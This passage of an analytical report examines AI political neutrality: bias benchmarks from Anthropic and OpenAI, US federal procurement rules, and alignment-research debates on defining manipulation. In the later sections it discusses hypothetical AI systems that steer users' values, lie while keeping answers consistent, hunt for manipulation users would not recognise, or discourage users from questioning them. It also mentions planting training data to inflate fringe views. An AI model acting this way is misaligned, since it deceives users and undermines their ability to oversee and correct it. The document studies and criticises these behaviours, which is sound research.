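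Models can apply balance too widely. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. On ordinary political opinions, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints, GPT-4o gave them in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers on only 75% of a small sample. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

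### Treating mirrored requests alike

Suppose one parent asks for a letter urging the school board to keep the vaccine requirement, and another asks for a letter urging the board to drop it. By this definition, a neutral chatbot puts equal effort into both. Researchers can test for this without deciding who is right. For example, they can check whether one parent got three careful paragraphs while the other got a few bullet points.

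The test works less well for questions about evidence. "What research shows that the vaccine doesn't cause autism?" and "What research shows that it does?" have the same form, but the evidence for the two claims isn't equal. A chatbot could give equally impressive answers only by exaggerating the evidence for a link or hiding the evidence against one.

A chatbot could also pass the test by writing two equally bad letters. Many people don't ask for a letter at all, but ask what schools should do. That question has no opposing request to compare it with, so a chatbot could write equally good letters for both parents while telling everyone who is undecided to support the requirement. The test also depends on which two requests the researchers pair up, and neither request here represents a parent who wants to keep the requirement but add religious exemptions.

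### Equal approval from opposing groups

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it. The neutral answer is the one that all sides approve of equally and at the highest rate possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for a text that all the major participants in a dispute accept as a fair account of their views.

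Let a₁(y) and a₂(y) be the shares of the two sides that approve of answer y. Exact ties will be rare, so a practical version of the rule is to choose the answer with the highest value of

min(a₁(y), a₂(y))

which is the approval rate on the less satisfied side. The table applies this to the father's question, with invented figures.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Lower figure |
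|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the requirement | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| Argues for leaving it to parents | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Gives both cases and reports that studies found no link with autism | 62% | 48% | 48% |
| Gives both cases and doesn't mention autism | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last answer narrowly wins, although it omits the fact the father may most need. Stray expects accurate answers to earn more approval, because people who care about evidence won't approve of an answer that leaves out something important. The invented figures include this effect, with supporters' approval dropping from 62% to 50% when the answer omits the studies. But the opponents' approval was the lower figure, so its small rise decides the result, which means a group that is wrong about the facts can in effect block a correction.

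The result also depends on how the researchers define the sides. Suppose that 60% of the opponents object only to compulsion, while the other 40% believe that the vaccine causes autism. The answer that reports the studies is approved by 70% of those who object only to compulsion and 15% of those who believe in the link. Overall approval among opponents is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 48%, as in the table. Half of each group approves of the answer that doesn't mention autism.

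If the two sides are the supporters and the people who object to compulsion, the answer that includes the studies now wins, because its lowest approval from either side is 62%, compared with 50% for the other answer. If the people who believe in the link count as a third side, that answer's lowest approval falls to 15% and it loses. Whether the father learns about the studies therefore depends on which groups count as sides.

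Stray would include only positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and calls this perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal. A chatbot needn't mention flat-earth arguments whenever someone asks about the shape of the earth, but Stray thinks it should include them if the user believes the earth is flat, in the hope that the better arguments will win. Someone could exploit the rule by planting text in the training data that makes a fringe position look popular. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, a commentary on the proposal, Slachmuijlder (2025) adds that people with better access to developers could have too much influence over what counts as neutral.

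Stray bases the moral case for equal approval on equal respect for the people who hold the opinions, and it doesn't require every opinion to have equal merit. Stray compares this approach to the work of conflict mediators, who try to be on everyone's side at once. An answer that both sides consider fair could persuade many people and still meet the definition, which Stray regards as acceptable.

On the most divisive subjects, even the best answer may satisfy few people, since partisans tend to see balanced news reports as biased against them. Stray had a small Llama model write three answers on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Without running a survey, Stray judged that the answer giving arguments on both sides would probably do best, but suggested that the highest approval any answer could get equally from both sides might be only 20%.

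### Disclosing a lean

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, and four of them allow a system to favour one side. A developer could label individual answers as biased, publish a "political nutrition label" that describes the whole system's leanings and where they may come from, or have the system mirror each user's politics. Society could also rely on many systems with different leanings, much as it relies on many newspapers.

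Mirroring users' politics is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce people's existing biases. Offering a variety of systems helps only if the systems differ and people know how they differ. Labels that disclose a model's bias give users more control and may help them choose a chatbot, but they may not protect users from the chatbot's influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people who know about a model's bias can still be influenced by it. Similarly, warnings failed to protect the writers in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' autocomplete experiment.

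### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure political bias

Anthropic mainly tests how models treat mirrored requests, which ask for the same task from opposing political sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of these requests across 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A separate score measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

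| Model | Even-handed treatment of the pair | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini had the best score for even-handedness and Llama had the worst, but Gemini acknowledged opposing views no more often than Llama did. A model can treat both sides alike by writing an equally one-sided essay for each. The ranking would have been different if Anthropic had defined neutrality as presenting all sides.

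The choice of grader made less difference. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85%. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them didn't do what the user asked. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with one.

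Anthropic's latest even-handedness score, from October 2026, is 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that the pages it checked did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The site, which is itself machine-run, tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so the test can neither confirm nor refute the 99% score.

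OpenAI's test focuses on whether a user's political slant affects the answer. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

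In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models. It found about 30% less bias in GPT-5, which is no longer its newest model. The models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and its own model's ratings.

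Neither company measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. Anthropic looked at single replies, but a lean may emerge only over a long conversation. OpenAI left out answers that depend on web search. The results also do not show how a model tilts text it edits for users, which can differ from the opinions it states.

### The US government's neutrality order

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its 2025 results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". President Trump had signed an executive order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

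Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

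The ban on building in ideological judgments concerns developers' intentions, so it doesn't clearly cover a lean that nobody intended. A developer can also satisfy the disclosure requirement by releasing documents such as the system prompt or test results, which is closer to transparency, in Fisher and colleagues' sense, than to equal treatment. The order also takes a side in a political dispute about what counts as ideology by giving DEI as its only example of a dogma.

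In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. The memo repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, but the memo sets no minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

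Putting the principles into contracts proved difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the government, published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, according to JD Supra (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to a later draft. Its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points.

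The final clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

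The Pentagon kept more of the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with the White House directives. The memo also supplies standard contract language, which each part of the department can adapt to the risks of a particular purchase.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that GSA's changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. Suppose a federal agency's chatbot answered the father's question about school rules and added that studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism. An official who disliked the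 addition could call it unsolicited ideological content even though it is accurate.

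## Whether "do not steer" can be a safety objective

A developer might try to avoid these disputes by training a chatbot not to steer anyone. The developer would then have to state that aim clearly enough to tell which answers violate it.

The aim "do not steer" might be incoherent, like an instruction to find the largest whole number, in which case developers should drop it. It might be coherent but useless, because only a system that does nothing can satisfy it, in which case they should replace it. Or it might be vague but usable, like an instruction to drive carefully, which most drivers manage to follow though nobody can define it exactly. In that case, developers may only need good judges of whether a system meets the aim.

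### A formal definition of influence

The most precise definition comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In its model, a person passes through a sequence of cognitive states over time:

ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …)

The system's policy, π, affects how likely each sequence is. The policy influences the person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing.

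Suppose that, without a chatbot, the woman deciding whether her father should move into a care home has a 40% chance of putting his safety first by next week. Under the definition, a chatbot that changes the chance to 41% or 39% influences her. So does one that tells her the home has closed, because cognitive states include beliefs. The definition sets no minimum size for a change and doesn't separate good changes from bad ones.

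Influence is also broader than steering. A chatbot that randomly nudged half its users towards care homes and the other half away from them would influence every user without steering users as a group.

The definition is coherent, but applying it requires knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, which is hard to establish for a search engine that a billion people already use. The paper accepts that inaction can be difficult to define in practice and recommends extra caution about influence in those cases.

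### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives that a developer might give a system. They differ mainly in whose preferences decide how good each step was.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any change that people end up approving of |
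| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can trap people in their old preferences, or still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Can still change people, and can't aim for anything better than their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter the course of their preferences | Often permits only inaction |
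| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can't raise its score by making the person easier to please. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to challenge the idea that this makes the scoring safe. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

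In the paper, Derek the poet scores each step of his new life at −10. If Derek before the change would score each of those steps at +10, and both would score a step without poetry at 0, then making him a poet for five steps earns +50 by his initial preferences, and leaving him alone earns 0. So the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although Derek the poet would score the five steps at −50. The objective rewards an action that changes Derek's preferences even though it ignores the change when scoring the result.

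Optimizing for people's initial preferences can also trap them in those preferences. Bob's recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him that way and to pull him back if he recovers. Retraining the system later may not help, since Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The paper also describes a user called Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would eventually have come to question them.

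A developer could instead use the preferences that the person would have had without the system. This lets Charlie's standards change if he would have changed his mind on his own. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the assistant still pushes him. It also accepts those preferences as the standard, however bad they are. If a lonely teenager would have drifted into extremism without the system, the objective scores the later steps by an extremist's preferences.

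Another option is to forbid any difference from inaction and let the system do its best within that limit. This protects Derek, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing. A chatbot following it could not tell the woman anything about care homes that might change her mind.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, permits influence that is "unambiguously" desirable. A policy passes if

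EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the total score that the policy can expect by the preferences in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that no other passing policy improves on for some of these preferences without being worse for others. A statistics tutor could pass. If a student's current preferences score the lessons at +2 compared with no tutor, and the preferences she would have afterwards score them at +20, both approve.

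But the preferences of any reachable state can block an action, even if only a very different policy would produce that state. Suppose the tutor could make the student despise mathematics by behaving badly, so that she would score the same lessons at −1. That version of her will never exist if the tutor behaves well, but her preferences still block the lessons. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the less the rule may allow it to do. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because Bob and the conspiracy theorist he could become want opposite things.

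The ban on any difference and the requirement of universal approval are both coherent, but close to useless for a chatbot meant to inform people. The paper gives counterexamples to eight objectives but doesn't prove that every possible objective fails.

A more general obstacle is that cases with identical numbers can deserve opposite judgments. The numbers could be the same if Bob's recommender led him to love mathematics instead of conspiracy theories, and no objective that uses only those numbers can allow the first change and rule out the second. More data about Bob wouldn't help, because the model already includes full knowledge of how his preferences would change. Somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable. This rules out a purely mathematical definition of unwanted influence, but it doesn't make the idea incoherent.

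### Penalties for changing people

Researchers have proposed other solutions on online forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Byrnes (2026) reviews many of them in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and finds none that works for the kind of AI Byrnes studies, which would be modelled on the human brain.

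The AI safety researcher Max Harms wanted an AI system to leave people in control of it, but could not find a formal way to separate counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, Harms suggested penalising both. The penalty grows as the values a person is likely to have under the system's policy diverge from those they would have if the system did nothing. Harms called this "a bad choice" because it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

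Byrnes thought the stopgap was worse than that, since plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that the penalty should apply to changes in people's final values, not their plans. On this view, a system may tell someone that the store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it should not use intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism may have been overstated, but had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into a brain-like AI's motivation.

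Harms's distinction keeps the penalty from being useless, because a chatbot could answer many factual questions without changing anyone's final values. But a change in beliefs is hard to tell from a change in final values. A true story about pigs might show someone who already opposes suffering that farms cause more of it than they thought, or it might make them care more than before, and they may not know which happened. Ordinary help can also change priorities, as it briefly did in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, even though the chatbots recommended nothing.

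The penalty can also discourage an assistant from protecting its user. Suppose a cult would have converted a man if he had no AI assistant. An assistant that helps him see through the recruiter makes his values differ from what they would have been without it, so it incurs the penalty.

A related idea is to limit a system's overall impact on the world, on the theory that changing a person's goals has unusually large consequences. Byrnes objects that true facts can have large consequences too. A doctor who tells a patient about a tumour changes nearly everything the patient was planning to do, but nobody would call that manipulation. For widely used systems, a limit on the impact of each conversation has the opposite problem, because it would allow a slight bias that the system repeats in millions of them.

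### What people would conclude on reflection

Perhaps we should compare what people come to think with what they would think after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions, rather than with what they would think if left alone. A chatbot would then counsel people when it moved them towards that reflective conclusion and manipulate them when it moved them away. This standard would allow teaching, but not a recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, assuming he would reject the theories on reflection.

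Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but doubts that ideal reflection has a definite result. A person who thought about one question forever might go mad, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. Byrnes also doesn't know how to train a system to pursue something so abstract, so the standard may be useless in practice even if it is coherent.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) helps show that the standard could work when preferences change because people learn something or reason more carefully. A system could then try to infer what someone would want if they thought harder. Other changes come from drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation. A woman who cares less about her career after having a child hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake, and her new values aren't more informed than her old ones. Asking what she would want if better informed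 therefore doesn't settle which values a system should serve.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in *Our values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable*, using a 1950 survey. When Americans were first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, only 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% then supported the communist ones.

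If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions changed the answers of at least 37% of people. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer showed their true values. Many of them probably had some attachment to both press freedom and their country, and the first question brought one of these to mind. Their values were underdetermined, meaning that nothing about them settled the answer.

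Even long reflection might not settle what people value, if the result depended on what they considered first. A chatbot would then have no single conclusion to move them towards. This is a good argument that one proposed standard, the correct endpoint of reflection, is incoherent for loosely held values. It doesn't apply to everything people value, and Armstrong allows that some of those surveyed must have had firm views. Manipulation is also still a coherent idea, because a pollster who chose the order of the questions to get a particular answer would be manipulating the result even though no true answer existed.

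Armstrong concludes instead that somebody has to choose how to resolve underdetermined values, and that this choice itself depends on values. For example, people who wonder whether drunkenness reveals what they really want will probably decide while sober.

### Judging a system by its aims

Developers could train a system to avoid plainly bad methods, such as threats and false information. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) doubts that a list of forbidden methods would be enough. (A corrigible system is roughly one that helps its users and keeps them in control.) Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire can't look through them all, so the valet could favour one nephew by putting the right photos on top, although a representative selection seems fairer.

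But suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animal welfare, health or the needs of the billionaire's own community. Each fits the billionaire's vague wishes and could lead to a different will. It isn't clear what a representative selection would be.

A sufficiently persuasive system could steer people without using bad methods. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what would follow if a pleasant ten-minute conversation were the same as brainwashing. People see nothing wrong with such conversations partly because no human can overwhelm most others in ten minutes. In experiments so far, chatbots are not close to that, even when they argue openly for one side.

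Armstrong concludes that one would have to judge a system by its outcomes, which requires an ideal outcome to compare them with. In a reply to the 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposes judging the system by its aims instead. A user can ask what the system is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants the user to adopt a certain value, the user can object, and a corrigible system will stop. If the system lies, it will have to keep its other answers consistent with the lie, and further questions may expose the lie.

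Wei Dai responds that an honest system could still mislead people. It might give too much weight to certain arguments in moral philosophy and explain them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, receive honest answers and still end up with a mistaken value. Christiano accepts this. He aims to leave people no worse off than they would be after reflecting in the normal way, not to rule out moral error.

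A stricter version of the same approach is to build a system that provides relevant information but doesn't care what people conclude from it. This fits the common feeling that information is suspect when someone chose it to produce a particular opinion. Byrnes likes much about the idea but rejects it because explaining something well requires caring whether the listener understands.

A father may believe that a vaccine causes autism because his son's symptoms appeared soon after an injection. A good explainer notices that he is treating one event as the cause of another because it came first, looks for an example that would make the mistake clear, and tries a different one if that fails. These steps are a plan to change what he believes. A system with no goal for what he believes has no reason to take them. Byrnes wants AI systems to explain surprising discoveries about AI safety to people,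 so losing this kind of explanation would be serious.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests a compromise in which the system tries to help people understand the evidence and arguments, but doesn't try to make them accept the conclusion. If the father can explain the studies accurately and still distrusts them, the system stops. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, since an explainer can want people to understand an argument without wanting them to agree with it. However, the system still decides which arguments the father should understand, and Xu and colleagues' search summaries changed attitudes just through which true statements they included.

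Another commenter proposes checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. If a chatbot is manipulating people into wanting pink ponies, an observer who knows nothing about those people can still predict what they will end up wanting. If it is counselling them, people with different values should end up wanting different things. Researchers could test this by giving the same chatbot to people who start with different priorities. The test suits questions of value better than questions of fact, where good teaching should bring everyone to the same answer.

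A larger problem with judging aims is that the systems people use today can steer without trying to. The models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiments tilted users' posts even though they were instructed to preserve the meaning, and nothing suggests that they were trying to change anyone's opinion. "Do not try to steer" may be a usable aim, but a system that is indifferent to what readers conclude could satisfy it completely and still tilt every text it edits.

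### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

Byrnes is looking for what some alignment researchers call a "True Name", a definition precise enough to hold up even when a powerful system looks for ways around it. He fears that a future AI with the goals of giving people pleasure and respecting their norms might gradually shift those norms until people approved of spending their lives on heroin drips. A vague dislike of manipulation might not stop the system, because it could regard each small step as helpful advice.

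Byrnes argues that manipulation probably has no True Name, because the ordinary concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. People tend to imagine someone's wishes as the start of a chain of causes. When a man presses a button because he wants to, they trace the action back no further than him. But if he presses it because a swindler lied to him about what it does, they trace the action back to the swindler and say that the swindler manipulated him.

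People's wishes have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and earlier conversations, so the chain of causes never starts with the person. The better someone can predict a wish from its causes, the less it seems to be an exercise of free will. A very capable AI system could predict people's wishes extremely well. Byrnes expects that it would model people like any other physical system that responds to being pushed, and that the distinction between their own wishes and implanted ones would break down.

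Word choice adds to the trouble, because people tend to call influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes gives the example of the book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title uses "influence" rather than "manipulate."

If this argument is right, a precise ban on manipulation is incoherent, since it would refer to something that doesn't exist. But a concept can remain useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. People who thought heat was an invisible fluid could still tell a hot stove from a cold one, and physicists later explained the difference better. Byrnes accepts this and looks for a similar way to save the concept of manipulation. In the comments, Byrnes explains that the discussion of free will was meant to show that nobody should take a precise definition for granted. The main evidence that no such definition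 exists is that attempts to find one have failed so far.

It seems possible to define some kinds of manipulation without referring to free will. One commenter describes deception as giving someone false or partial information, which predictably leads them to form false beliefs and act on them in ways that serve the deceiver. This definition refers only to beliefs, preferences and predictions. It covers a swindler, but not a chatbot that changes how much someone cares about pigs by telling them the truth.

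Abram Demski, another researcher whose work Byrnes discusses, suggests that the concept could depend on an observer's limited knowledge without being an illusion. Temperature is a useful concept for someone who can't track every molecule. In the same way, an agent could be something whose goals are easier to predict than its actions, like a chess grandmaster who will win with moves a novice can't foresee. Byrnes replies that this definition doesn't identify manipulation. A man brainwashed by an AI system into wanting as many paperclips as possible would still count as an agent if he pursued them ingeniously.

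John Wentworth gives an indirect reason to think that non-manipulation has a precise definition. Intelligent systems solve hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones. When someone plans a dinner party, one part of their mind might work on buying food and another on the guest list. If the part working on food could make all the others think about food, it might do its job better, but the party would suffer. Any capable mind must therefore have some way to stop its parts from hijacking one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which would give non-manipulation a True Name.

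Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't reveal the definition. Byrnes answers that human minds aren't divided so neatly, and that people keep the larger goal at the back of their minds while working on part of it. Wentworth replies that people often do lose sight of the larger goal.

Wentworth's argument gives some reason to think non-manipulation is a coherent idea, but even if the argument is right, a definition based on it might not help with advice about what to value. The parts of a mind planning a party share a goal, which determines which takeovers do harm. But a woman deciding how much her father's safety matters compared with his independence may have no further goal that settles the question.

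### Legitimate changes in values

Some researchers ask which changes in people's values are legitimate, instead of defining manipulation. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* starts from the premises that human values can change, that some changes are problematic and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence people's values. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* is a workshop paper that makes the same argument.

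The duty not to prevent legitimate change counts against any objective that simply keeps people as they are. Harms's penalty would violate this duty by discouraging good conversations about philosophy, and scoring by initial preferences would do so by holding Charlie to his old habits of thought.

Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person determined it themselves. This test works in many ordinary cases, such as distinguishing someone who takes up religion after years of study from someone who does so under pressure from a cult. It is less helpful when a person's later wishes conflict with their earlier ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice tells her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are her own, so the test can't settle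 which one the assistant should follow.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) consider such preferences important for separating permissible change from manipulation. A chatbot could ask people about them before it influences them, and Alice might say that she wants her earlier instruction to hold for a month, whatever she says in the meantime. The formal model behind the eight objectives can't express such wishes directly, because it scores actions but not changes in preferences. Adding them might help with Alice, but Wei Dai notes that people may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. Where they have no view, how their values develop will depend largely on the system's own habits.

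Demski proposes a more formal test of legitimacy in a comment on Byrnes's essay. It draws on the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which describes how people should treat their own future opinions:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p

The principle is that someone who learned they would consider claim A 80% likely tomorrow should consider it 80% likely today. It has exceptions, since nobody should defer to the opinions they will have when drunk or after someone has systematically misled them. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise. Many people refuse to try heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the preferences it would give them.

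This test is usefully applied before people are influenced, so a brainwashed person's gratitude doesn't count. But a charming, dishonest adviser would pass it, because people who trust the adviser expect their opinions to improve. Demski offers the test as a way of using the word "legitimate", not as a full account, which Demski expects to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agrees that legitimacy is a more helpful idea than non-manipulation but doesn't think it has a True Name either.

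In practice, legitimate and illegitimate changes can look the same in the data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what a developer should do when people's moral judgments shift over time. The developer should give later judgments more weight in training if people are gradually working out what they think, but treat the variation as noise if their answers vary at random. Choosing between these requires knowing why the judgments shifted, which a record of people's answers may not reveal.

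These accounts don't provide a formula, but they identify facts that matter, such as whether the person wanted the change beforehand and what caused it. They therefore support the conclusion that "do not steer people illegitimately" is vague but usable, as long as someone can find out those facts.

### Helping people without a definition

Teachers, doctors and friends change what people believe and want while helping them, and they usually do so acceptably without a theory of legitimate influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* cites this as grounds for cautious optimism that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable trade-offs, even if no objective is best in every case.

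Byrnes doubts that the comparison is reassuring. When people learn to predict and change what others want, they mostly use that ability to the full and describe it as leadership or inspiration. A more capable AI system might do the same, sincerely or not. Human helpfulness may also depend on people's limited abilities, since a friend who wants to change someone's values usually can't do it very well.

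Several commenters think human judgment could still be good enough. A user could tell a system not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. If the system said it planned to keep describing possible futures in ways that make pink ponies look appealing, the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter objects that a system with its own aims could search for methods the user wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or could steer the user away from asking. The arrangement therefore works only if the system already wants to follow the instruction, and Byrnes doesn't know how to build that motivation securely.

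Consent has similar limits. People can agree in advance to let a therapist or coach change their attitudes, and that makes many otherwise suspicious methods acceptable. But one of the commenters points out that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel the therapist or coach manipulated them.

Researchers have already written working criteria for present-day chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations for signs that the AI distorted a user's values. Its labeling instructions require explicit evidence that something the AI said or did caused a change in the user's values or regret about such a change. They exclude users who say a therapist showed them they were wrong and users who regret an action without connecting it to the AI. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a moral position, resenting having left a moral judgment to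 the AI, and fully adopting the AI's moral framing but later rejecting it.

Two people could often agree on how these criteria apply to a conversation without sharing a definition of manipulation. But the criteria catch only influence that users come to regret. If the chatbot has completely won a user over, the user won't complain, and the labeller must answer "no" or "unknown". The count of distorted values is therefore likely to be too low, and the most successful influence is the hardest to find. The criteria also apply to one conversation at a time, so they can't reveal a slight lean that disturbs nobody but appears in millions of conversations.

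A developer could find that kind of lean without defining manipulation. It could set a narrower target, for example that a chatbot should shift users' average view of a contested policy by no more than one point on a 100-point scale, compared with a balanced page of information. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 10,000 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a one-point shift, and a company with a billion users could manage an experiment of that size.

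Such a target is coherent and doesn't force the chatbot to stay silent, but it works only because someone has chosen the policy, the comparison and the permitted shift. It also needs an exception for correcting mistakes. If many users opposed a vaccine requirement because they believed the vaccine causes autism, a chatbot that told them about the evidence might shift the average by several points, and the developer would have to decide whether that counted as a failure.

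## Rules about how a system may influence people

A developer can regulate how a chatbot changes people's minds instead of limiting how much it changes them. In schools, for example, a biology teacher may change what pupils believe about evolution, but may not invent evidence or recommend a textbook because the publisher pays for the recommendation. Such rules need no exception for correcting mistakes, because they permit even a large shift in opinion if the methods are acceptable.

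Suppose a city is about to vote on closing its centre to private cars, and 100,000 residents ask the same chatbot what the closure would do. Several rules could apply to the chatbot's answers.

### Truth and checkable reasons

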